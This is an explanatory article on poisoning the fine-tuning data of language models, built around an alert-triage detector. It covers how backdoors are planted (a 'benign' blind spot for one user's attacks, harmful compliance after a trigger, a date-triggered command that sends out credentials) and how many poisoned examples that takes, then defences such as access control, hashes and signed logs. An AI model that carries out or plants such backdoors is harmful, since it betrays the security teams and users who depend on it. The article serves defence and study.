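# Poisoned fine-tuning data: access control, anomaly scans and voting ensembles as defences

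## Fine-tuning, poisoned data and the terms used to measure them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters some of the examples, the developer trains on them as usual, and the finished model gives the answers the attacker wanted, at least on some inputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was software that wrote signatures for computer worms. Many companies now train a general language model further on a smaller dataset of their own, which attackers can also poison.

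### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a function that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its weights are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities; GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion of them. During pre-training, a developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. A pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet specialised for a particular task.

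Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Each example pairs an input *x* with a desired output *y*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the process as a move from the starting weights Φ₀ to new weights Φ₀ + ΔΦ, which training selects so as to maximise

Σ log P(*y* | *x*),

the sum, over all examples, of the log-probability that the model gives to the desired output. No term in that sum depends on whether *y* is true. A wrong answer pulls on the weights just as a right one does, which is why *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes poisoning as a way to make standard training optimise the attacker's objective by accident.

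Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so each new task produces another file as big as the original model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids this by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (*d* by *r*) and A (*r* by *k*), and the model computes with W₀ + BA. With *d* and *k* both at 12,288, the width of GPT-3, and *r* at 4, the full matrix has about 151 million entries and the adapter about 98,000. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the saved file for a GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

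*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the dataset exceeds the adapter's capacity. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods leave the weight matrices with very different structures. A poisoning result for one method therefore may not apply to the other.

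### A model that sorts security alerts

Suppose a company's security team fine-tunes a language model to read alerts from its monitoring software and label each one "attack" or "benign". The team does this to handle the volume of alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes security centres that often receive tens of thousands a day, few of them genuine threats. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the job clearly beat the best general-purpose models.

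A "benign" verdict is the most useful one to an attacker. In the system that *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tests, this verdict closes the alert if its confidence is at least 0.7, or 0.9 in one configuration. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) warns in its instructions to the model that an alert closed as benign may get no further human review, and that missing an attack is far worse than escalating a harmless event.

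### Where the examples come from, and who could alter them

Some labels come from people, such as the risk levels that security experts assigned to the alerts in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (2025). A company without enough experts may hire contractors, and a dishonest contractor can enter the wrong label. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of poisoning web pages.

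Logs are a second source. Anyone active on the company's network, including an intruder, generates events, and some of those events become training examples. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, call it active manipulation when outsiders can send samples directly to whoever collects the data, as users of a chatbot or a spam filter can. The intruder usually can't choose an event's label but has a good deal of control over what the event looks like. NIST gives an industrial example in which plant operators retrain their attack detectors on live sensor readings. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during training so that the detector later ignores signals from a sensor that really is corrupted.

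The team might also download data. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The publisher can alter such a dataset, and so can anyone who takes over the publisher's account. Some datasets are only lists of web links, so a stranger who buys one of the linked domains can replace its content.

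Finally, other models write training text. Souly and colleagues made part of their fine-tuning data with language models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and the CrowdStrike system relies partly on self-training, in which a model learns from model-generated outputs. Whoever controls the generating model, or the text it reads while generating, can influence what it writes. If that model has a blind spot, meaning a set of harmful inputs that it wrongly passes as harmless, a model trained on its labels can acquire the same blind spot.

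All of this lands in one stored dataset, and an employee or intruder with write access there can change anything, labels included.

An attacker may also offer the victim a trained model instead of poisoned data. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning because the attacker runs the training and can change the procedure as well as the examples.

### What the attacker is after

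Some poisoning lowers a model's performance on all kinds of input. NIST calls this availability poisoning, since the aim is to make the model useless. In the alert example, the labels become so unreliable that the team switches the model off. This kind of poisoning usually shows up in routine performance figures.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. The alert model might still catch intrusions in general but miss one particular kind of password theft. The attacker adds no special mark to the input, because the model has learned to get that kind of case wrong.

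A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase or a source name. For example, the alert model might label any attack as benign when the user name is "Alice", but label the same attack correctly under any other name. NIST notes that a backdoor attacker must influence both the training data, to plant the behaviour, and later inputs, to trigger it.

The distinction between the last two kinds is blurry. Fendley and colleagues allow for an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the chosen inputs unchanged because they already have the relevant feature. For example, an intruder using Alice's account doesn't need to insert her name, since every alert already contains it. In either case, the detector learns a blind spot from examples that pair the chosen inputs with the word "benign".

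Some of those examples have false labels, such as a record of a real attack by Alice marked "benign". Others have labels that a human checker would agree with, which is called clean-label poisoning. For example, a batch of harmless alerts might all contain an unusual program name and be correctly labelled "benign", in the hope that the model will treat the name itself as a sign of safety. NIST considers clean-label attacks more realistic because in practice someone other than the attacker often does the labelling. People can upload files to malware databases, for instance, but antivirus tools label them. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples.

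### Counting success and failure

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the planted behaviour appears as the attacker intended. If the team tests 50 attacks that contain the trigger and the model labels 45 of them "benign", the rate is 90%. The rate is meaningful only when compared with a clean model's rate on the same cases. If a clean model already labels 10 of the 50 "benign", the poison accounts for the other 35.

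Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs that the poisoning attack does not target. If a model gets 960 of 1,000 ordinary alerts right, its clean accuracy is 96%. Accuracy can mislead when attacks are rare. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested GPT-5, a general model from 2025, on 35 alerts, 5 of them attacks. The model recognised all 30 harmless alerts and 4 of the attacks, so its accuracy was 97.1% even though it missed a fifth of the attacks.

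True and false positive rates describe a scan of the training data. Say the dataset holds 10,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. A scan that flags 80 of the poisoned ones has a true positive rate of 80%. If it also flags 198 of the 9,900 clean ones, its false positive rate is 2%. That sounds low, but 198 of the 278 flagged examples are then innocent. Deleting them has a cost, because, as the Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection* warns, mistaken flags can remove legitimate but unusual examples. (Security staff use "false positive" for something else, an alert about harmless activity.)

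In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) describe a small experiment on this kind of model. They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. For the poisoned version, they added 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labelled "benign", and they kept another 100 like them for testing. They used two openly available models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4 billion.

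| Model | Accuracy on ordinary alerts | Alice's attacks passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama, clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% |
| Llama, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen, no fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, clean fine-tuning | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen, poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen consider the backdoor perfect, but the clean Qwen model already passed 71% of Alice's attacks, so poisoning accounts for only the remaining 29 percentage points in that model. They also see the poisoned model as looking like a huge improvement on the original, and it would to a team that compared it only with the untuned model.

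Another possible explanation for the poisoned models' results is that they label every alert "benign". Both scored 82.7% on ordinary test alerts, while the untuned Qwen scored 17.3%. These are the scores we would expect if 17.3% of those alerts were malicious, the poisoned models always answered "benign" and Qwen always answered "malicious". That share is plausible, given that 15% of the whole set is malicious. Constant answers would also explain why the poisoned models labelled all of Alice's attacks benign and Qwen labelled none of them benign. In that case, Alice's name is not a trigger, and the poisoned models would pass anyone's attacks. A separate count for attacks by other users would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't give one.

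Souly and colleagues guard against this sort of ambiguity by also measuring near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs that contain something similar but not identical to the trigger. For the alert model, such inputs could be attacks under the name "Alicia".

### What each side knows and controls

Research on data poisoning usually assumes that the attacker controls a limited number of training examples but not the training code or the weights. Souly and colleagues assume that the attacker can rewrite a fixed number of examples in any way and wants to stay hidden, so the model must work normally when the trigger is absent.

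Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge vary more. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's design and the training settings, and in the hardest tests also knows the defences. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the answers. Grey-box covers everything in between. An insider who has read the team's training scripts is close to white-box, while an intruder who can only see which of his actions draw a response is close to black-box. The white-box assumption is strong, but NIST defends it as a test of the worst case. According to Fendley and colleagues, many papers that call their attack data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure.

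The defender normally holds the dataset and runs the training, but does not know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is, or whether there has been an attack. Some defences need more. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that methods applied after training use full access to the model's internals and a small set of examples known to be clean. For the alert team, the clean set might be a few hundred alerts that senior analysts have checked by hand, provided the attacker has not tampered with those too.

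Three of the countermeasures NIST lists act on the data or on how the team trains with it. Access control restricts who can add, change or delete training examples. Scans search the dataset for patterns known to be malicious, or for examples that differ statistically from the rest or from a trusted reference set. With voting, the team trains several models on different subsets of the data and uses their majority answer as the output.

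## How poisoned examples make a detector miss chosen attacks, and how many it takes

A poisoned detector can miss every attack from one source and still perform as well as before on everything else. The simplest example is a linear detector, which adds up a number for each feature of an alert and flags the alert if the total is above zero.

### A blind spot in a linear detector

Suppose the detector looks at two features. Let *a* be 1 if an alert shows signs of an attack and 0 if it doesn't. Let *m*, the source marker, be 1 if the alert comes from one particular server and 0 if it comes from anywhere else. After training on clean data, the score is

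*s* = 4*a* + 0*m* − 2.

An attack scores +2, so the detector flags it. A harmless alert scores −2 and passes. The server makes no difference. An attacker now adds attacks from that server with the label "benign", and after training on those as well the score is

*s* = 4*a* − 5*m* − 2.

| Alert | Score before poisoning | Score after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, other server | −2 | −2 |
| Attack, other server | +2 | +2 |
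| Harmless, marked server | −2 | −7 |
| Attack, marked server | +2 | −3 |

The detector now passes attacks from the marked server and classifies everything else as before. It would still catch a blatant attack from that server, though, if the attack's features added 8 instead of 4, because the score would be +1.

Training lowers the server's weight but leaves the attack weight at 4, even though every poisoned example contains both features, because the clean examples restore only the attack weight. In logistic regression, a standard way to train such a detector, the score becomes a probability of attack, P = 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Each example then moves each weight in proportion to (*y* − P) times the value of the feature, where *y* is 1 for the label "attack" and 0 for "benign". At the start, a poisoned example has P = 0.88 and *y* = 0, so it pushes both weights down by 0.88 units. A clean attack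 from another server has P = 0.88 and *y* = 1, so it pushes the attack weight up by 0.12 units, and by more if that weight has fallen. It doesn't move the server's weight, because its value of *m* is 0.

Only correctly labelled attacks from the same server can do that. If the other weights stay fixed, training settles where the predicted probability for that server's attacks equals the share of them with the label "attack". With 20 poisoned examples for every correct one, the share is 1 in 21, which corresponds to a score of about −3 and so to a weight of −5. With equal numbers, the score is 0 and the detector is undecided. A million extra alerts from other servers would change neither result. (Many training procedures also penalise large weights. Extra clean data can then matter, because it makes the poisoned examples a smaller part of the average error that the penalty competes with.)

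### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose the team tests this detector on 10,000 alerts, 20 of which are attacks from the marked server. If the detector misses all 20, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, for example from 96.0% to 95.8%. Accuracy at that level varies by about that much between random samples of 10,000 alerts, so the drop would look like noise.

The share of attacks caught drops more visibly. If 300 of the 10,000 alerts are attacks, the 20 misses lower it by almost 7 points. A separate count for each server would make the problem obvious, with 0 of 20 attacks caught on the marked server, but only if the test set contains enough attacks from each server. It may contain none from the marked one, because the attacker is saving the marker for later. Worse, a team might set aside a random part of its dataset for testing after the poisoning. The marked attacks in the test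 set are then also labelled "benign", and each miss counts as a correct answer.

Older detectors have the same weakness. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made a spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages, and used a more focused attack to stop victims from receiving particular emails. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors without controlling the labels. They chose the trigger features with tools that explain a classifier's decisions.

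### A language model that dismissed one user's alerts

In their November 2025 experiment with Alice's alerts, Karlsen and Eilertsen built something close to the linear detector on top of a language model. They replaced the model's output layer, which normally scores every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, with a small one that scores only two answers, benign and malicious. To select an answer, the new layer applies a linear function to the representation, the list of numbers that the rest of the model uses to encode the alert. Fine-tuning can change the representation too, so the model can learn combinations that a plain linear detector can't, such as "an attack, unless the user is Alice".

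Holding back a tenth of the data for testing left about 90 poisoned examples and about 135 correctly labelled attacks for training, so about 40% of the attacks in the training data were labelled "benign".

That is a lot of poisoned data for making a detector miss one user's attacks. In the linear detector, each poisoned example lowers the attack weight as well as the marker's weight, and a short training run may end before the correct examples have raised the attack weight again. The detector then misses attacks from every user, which may have happened with both of the poisoned models.

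Karlsen and Eilertsen tested only one amount of poisoned data and report no repeated runs. Their alerts all share one simple format, and they acknowledge that real security logs are far more varied. The size of their ordinary test set is unclear. A tenth of 1,000 alerts would be 100, but both poisoned models scored 82.7%, which is impossible on 100 alerts. The experiment is decent evidence that about 90 false labels can make a small model dismiss one user's attacks, but poor evidence that the model's other detection still works. It also doesn't show whether 20 false labels would have been enough.

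### 250 documents for models of very different sizes

Researchers used to assume that the dose of poison should be measured as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues tested that assumption in October 2025 by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power well. The largest models therefore read 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times.

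The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. For every size of model, 100 poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough and produced increases above 200 at the end of training. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

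The backdoors weren't equally strong, though. According to descriptions of the curves published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the smallest model ended with an increase of about 240 when trained on 250 poisoned documents, while the others were mostly between 400 and 520 late in training. With 500, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so their threshold may be only a little above 100, the number that failed.

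The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data, so two effects could have cancelled out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, but more clean text might dilute the poison. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text. The attack succeeded after about the same number of poisoned documents each time, so dilution had little effect on its own over this fourfold range of clean data.

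Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another behaviour. They taught a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen equal numbers of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though the poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch, the group of examples processed before each weight update. They suggest that the model has to go through a certain number of successive updates that include poison.

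### The dose in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning matters more to a security team that adapts an existing model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already refuses harmful requests, on three kinds of example: ordinary requests with ordinary answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which pair a harmful request containing a trigger phrase with a harmful answer. They shuffled the examples together, trained on each one once, and repeated every setting five times.

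Again the number of poisoned examples was the main factor, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers looked more closely at one model fine-tuned on a dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and behaved normally on every test without it. With phrases that resembled the trigger, it behaved normally 93% of the time.

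General ability tests would not have exposed this model as poisoned. On 100 easy science questions, the original Llama got 95 right, the poisoned version got 75 and a version fine-tuned without poison got 50. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the models' trouble with answering by letter, and they think the poisoned version may have done better than the other fine-tuned model because its training set was more varied.

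Souly and colleagues also attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's online fine-tuning service. The task was again to answer in German after a trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. Making GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than making Llama do so. OpenAI doesn't publish how its service trains models, so they can't tell whether the cause is the training method, the settings or the size of the model.

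They also fitted formulas to these results. With β poisoned examples in a dataset of *n*, the attack success rate for Llama is roughly

0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

Under this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 20 when *n* is 100,000. An 80% success rate takes about 30 and 34. The attacker therefore needs three or four more examples when the dataset is 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same data. These counts are also unreliable as exact figures. Their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, (2/*n*)^(0.9^β), gives 80% success at 32 poisoned examples in 1,000, but the real runs needed at least 50. Rounding could explain the gap, because a base slightly above 0.9 would give a much higher count.

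The training settings affected the number of poisoned examples needed far more than the amount of clean data did. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth in GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Llama learned the backdoor most reliably when the poisoned examples were spread throughout the data. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them removed it almost completely.

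Far fewer well-chosen examples also weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned versions of GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 and 180 examples, then trained them further on German questions with English answers, which directly contradict the habit of answering in German. About 100 of these, none of which needed to contain the trigger, brought the attack success rate below 30%.

### Behaviours that take more poison

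Models easily learn to produce gibberish or change language. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands, to add a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker once the date given to the agent reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and benign examples separately over 161 training runs of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

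No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned fraction. Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that whether the backdoor is installed depends on the number of poisoned examples, as in Souly's experiments, though their benign data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and almost the same training error had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

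The proportion of poisoned examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned examples didn't outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed within 2%, and the models above that rate misbehaved often enough for someone to notice without knowing the trigger. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor therefore needs a minimum number of poisoned examples but also has to keep their share of the data below some limit.

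Planting such behaviour in pre-training, and keeping it through all the later stages, is harder still. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pre-training text of a 4-billion-weight model and then turned it into an agent with clean data. The trigger, a rare string of characters, was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command. They gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as working if it succeeded at least once. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack worked on 20.0% of tasks. With 2,500 documents, a two-hundredth of that amount, it worked on only 1.4%, and without the trigger it never worked. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to make a model produce gibberish.

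That comparison used one training run per dose, and an intermediate dose did slightly worse than the smallest, so the low figures are noisy. All the runs used the same 100 billion tokens of text, so a smaller number of poisoned examples was also a smaller fraction of the data, and the experiment can't show which of the two weakened the attack.

The choice of trigger changed the result as much as the dose did. At a dose of 0.1%, the rare string worked on an average of 10.5% of tasks over three runs, whereas file paths containing a particular company's name worked on 92.7%. The test paths did not appear in the poisoned text. The second kind of trigger is more relevant to a security team because it is based on identity, like Alice's name in an alert.

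### Poison that works by fraction

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides contrary evidence from an experiment on a poison with no trigger and no visible falsehoods. The poison is a set of short, ordinary answers from a model told to love a person, country or religion. A model fine-tuned on these answers picks up the preference, even if the researchers first delete every answer that mentions that person, country or religion.

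Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3, an open model from Google, on such answers with Catholicism as the target, then asked it 50 variants of "Name your favourite ...". They built datasets of 5,000 and 10,000 examples with different mixtures of poisoned and clean answers. The attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, both 40% poisoned. They report this dependence across their mixtures, which matters because this pair alone could also mean that the effect had already levelled off at 2,000 poisoned examples.

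The type of question also made a large difference. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended requests, the model named the target more than half the time. With 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended ones, it did so less than 20% of the time. The attack was stronger when the open-ended examples were topped up with poisoned answers to narrow questions than with clean answers.

The linear detector suggests why count might govern one kind of poison and fraction the other. A trigger has a weight of its own, which only examples with the trigger can move. Souly and colleagues put no trigger in their clean examples, so adding 99,000 more of these left the lesson about the trigger almost untouched. A general preference has no such private weight. Every example is evidence about how the model should answer, whether it comes from the poisoned set or the clean one. Suppose the model learns a single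 tendency *t*, and *p* poisoned examples pull it towards 1 while *c* clean ones pull it towards 0. The value that minimises the total squared error, *p*(*t* − 1)² + *ct*², is

*t* = *p* / (*p* + *c*).

This is simply the poisoned fraction. It is 0.4 for 2,000 in 5,000 and also 0.4 for 4,000 in 10,000.

The secrecy results in *SilentCall* fit this account. Whether the model learned the response to the trigger depended on the number of poisoned examples, while its behaviour without the trigger, where the benign examples are directly relevant, depended on the balance between poisoned and benign examples. The German questions with English answers also fit, since 100 relevant examples succeeded where a far larger number of unrelated ones, mixed in with the poison, had failed. But the relevant examples came after the poison, which is an advantage in itself.

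Another possible cause is the length of training. Souly and colleagues showed Llama each example once, whereas Draganov and colleagues usually tested their models after two passes through the data. If a run ends before the weights have settled, how far a weight has moved depends on the number of examples pushing it. In a longer run, opposing pushes have time to balance, so the proportion matters instead. The subtlety of the poison might matter too, because a faint preference is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in thousands of answers, while a phrase followed by German is unmistakable. But more examples should help to average out that variation, so if subtlety were the only cause, the count should matter as well.

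### Mixtures and models still to test

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding clean examples that contain the trigger. In their fine-tuning tests on Llama, Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, and none of the refusals had the trigger. When they increased the clean data a hundredfold, they added only unrelated requests. They therefore didn't test what happens when the refusals greatly outnumber the poison, or when some requests contain the trigger and get a refusal anyway. Draganov and colleagues also used only one mixture for the version of their poison with a trigger, 25,000 poisoned examples with 25,000 clean ones.

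Suppose an attacker slips 100 of Alice's attacks, labelled "benign", into a dataset of 100,000 alerts. If the dataset contains no other attacks by Alice, the fine-tuning results suggest that its size offers little protection. If it also contains 100 correctly labelled attacks by her, the linear detector would not clearly classify her attacks either way, and with 1,000 it would flag them again. None of these studies tested this on a fine-tuned language model. If the same holds there, a few hundred verified attacks from each important account would protect better than 100,000 extra alerts of no particular relevance.

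Creating a blind spot for one type of attack, such as one method of stealing passwords, probably depends on the fraction of similar attacks that are poisoned, rather than the fraction of the whole dataset. These poisoned examples have no separate marker, and any correctly labelled example of the same kind of attack weakens their effect. The tests of count used distinctive triggers or dates, and the test of fraction used a preference that applied everywhere, so neither matches this case.

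Anthropic notes that the pattern might not hold for models larger than 13 billion weights or for more complex behaviours. The fine-tuning evidence comes mostly from models of 4 to 12 billion weights, plus GPT-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The counts are also hard to compare across methods. The agents that needed at least 750 poisoned examples were trained through LoRA adapters, and their backdoor had to work 90% of the time to be considered successful. Llama needed only a few dozen examples, and the difference could come from the adapter, the stricter standard or the harder task.

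## Controlling who can change the training data

Access control is the most direct defence against poisoning, because an attacker who can't write to the training data can't poison it. It works without any knowledge of what the poison looks like. Two guides cover it in detail. *AI Data Security* (2025) is an information sheet that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. *Development-time threats* is part of a guide to AI security from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on secure software.

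### One alert on its way into the dataset

Suppose the monitoring software records someone copying stored passwords from a payroll server. The correct label is "attack", but the attacker wants the model to learn "benign".

The software sends the alert to a store of raw alerts. The software's account can add records to the store but can't change or delete them, and the analysts' accounts can only read them. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is that each account should have only the access its work requires. OWASP also recommends separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it, so that someone who breaks into one can't automatically reach the others.

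A contractor then labels the alert. Her account can do nothing except label the alerts assigned to her. A second person, who can reject the label but not edit it, has to approve it before the alert enters the dataset. A false label gets through only if the second person misses it or is also dishonest.

Approvers rarely have time to check everything. If they recheck a random 5% of labels and recognise every false one, a contractor who falsifies 50 labels has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of going undetected. With 20 false labels, the chance is 36%. A single wrong label looks like an honest mistake, so the team should count the errors each contractor makes.

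A record of origin stays with the alert and lists the server, the time, the labeller, the approver and any program that rewrote the text. The NSA sheet advises organisations to store each lasting change as a new entry with a description of what changed. The team can then find the original alert even if the model trains on a shortened version.

Before training, the team copies all approved alerts into a version of the dataset that nobody can edit. Corrections go into the next version. The team therefore knows which examples each model learned from, and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

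### How a hash check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so capitalizing one letter gives an unrelated result. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that has the same hash as a given file, and guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

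Suppose the team computes a hash of the frozen dataset on Monday and stores it where people with access to the dataset can't change it. On Friday, the training program hashes the data it has loaded. If the two hashes match, the data is bit-for-bit the same as on Monday. If an intruder changed the payroll alert's label on Wednesday, the hashes will differ. With a separate hash for each alert, the team can also see which alert changed. The check must cover the copy that the program trains on, because otherwise an intruder could swap the file after the check.

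A matching hash does not show that Monday's data was correct. If the contractor entered a false label on Sunday, the hash was computed with that label included, so the check will still pass.

Hash checks stop some attacks on public datasets but not others. An attacker can buy expired domains that a dataset links to and change the content there. The NSA sheet puts the cost of an effective attack at about $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of links to captioned images. A hash check stops this if the publisher computed the hashes before the content changed. An attacker can also exploit the known schedule on which Wikipedia releases copies of its text, editing pages just before a copy is made so that editors have no time to undo the changes. The sheet cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes of the released copy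 would still match, because the copy was already poisoned when it was hashed.

### Signatures and logs

Anyone who can replace both the dataset and the stored hash can make them match. Digital signatures address this problem by having the signer use a private key to compute a signature from the hash. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce a new one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. The NSA and its partners recommend signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. They also recommend signature methods that can withstand future quantum computers.

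The history of changes needs protection too. In an append-only log, people can add entries but can't alter old ones. One way to make tampering visible is to compute each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the entry, *h*ᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If an administrator rewrites entry 40, its hash changes and so does every later one. He could recompute them all, so someone outside his control should keep a copy of the latest hash.

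The NSA sheet recommends a signed log so that no single party can change the data unnoticed. If the database fails its check at the start of a training run, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

### Retraining without a suspect source

Suppose the team learns in June that an intruder has been using the contractor's account since March. The record of origin identifies every alert labelled from that account, and the frozen versions show which models trained on them. The team removes or relabels these alerts and fine-tunes again from the original pre-trained model. If it used LoRA, the original weights are intact, so it only has to discard the adapter to return to that model.

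NIST classes this kind of retraining as exact machine unlearning. Approximate methods adjust the trained model to remove the influence of the unwanted data, which takes less computation but gives weaker guarantees. Even exact retraining can leave poison behind if the training data includes other alerts that the old model labelled, so the team has to trace and remove those labels as well.

Sometimes the team notices that the model has missed an attack before suspecting anyone of tampering with the training data. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces such a mistake back to the training examples that caused it. The tracing can start only after someone notices the mistake, and by then the intruder may have already achieved their goal.

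### What a valid signature can't show

Hashes and signatures can show who supplied an example and that nobody has changed it since, but they can't show that the supplier was honest. The NSA sheet notes this limit for content credentials, which are signed records of origin attached to a file. Content credentials help people judge whether a file is authentic, but can't by themselves show whether its content is true.

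An analyst who has permission to label alerts could mark the payroll theft "benign". Her permission and signature are genuine, the log is accurate and the hashes match, so only a person who disputes the label or a scan that flags it can keep it out of the dataset. The log helps afterwards by identifying everything else she labelled, and the prospect of being traced may deter her. OWASP suggests monitoring for suspicious changes, such as edits outside office hours, but an insider can poison data during a normal working day.

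An administrator is more dangerous if they can create accounts, approve changes and replace keys, so the people who manage permissions should not also approve data.

A false label can carry an honest contractor's signature. An attacker might have stolen her password, or malware on her computer might change the label before she signs it. A physical security key would stop an attacker who has only the password, but it wouldn't stop the malware. If she works for a labelling company that signs each delivery as a whole, the security team can't tell which worker supplied which label, so one compromised worker makes the entire delivery suspect.

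The NSA sheet advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data, but a supplier who hasn't noticed an intruder can sign one in good faith. OWASP lists compromised suppliers and false claims about origin among the limits of supply-chain controls.

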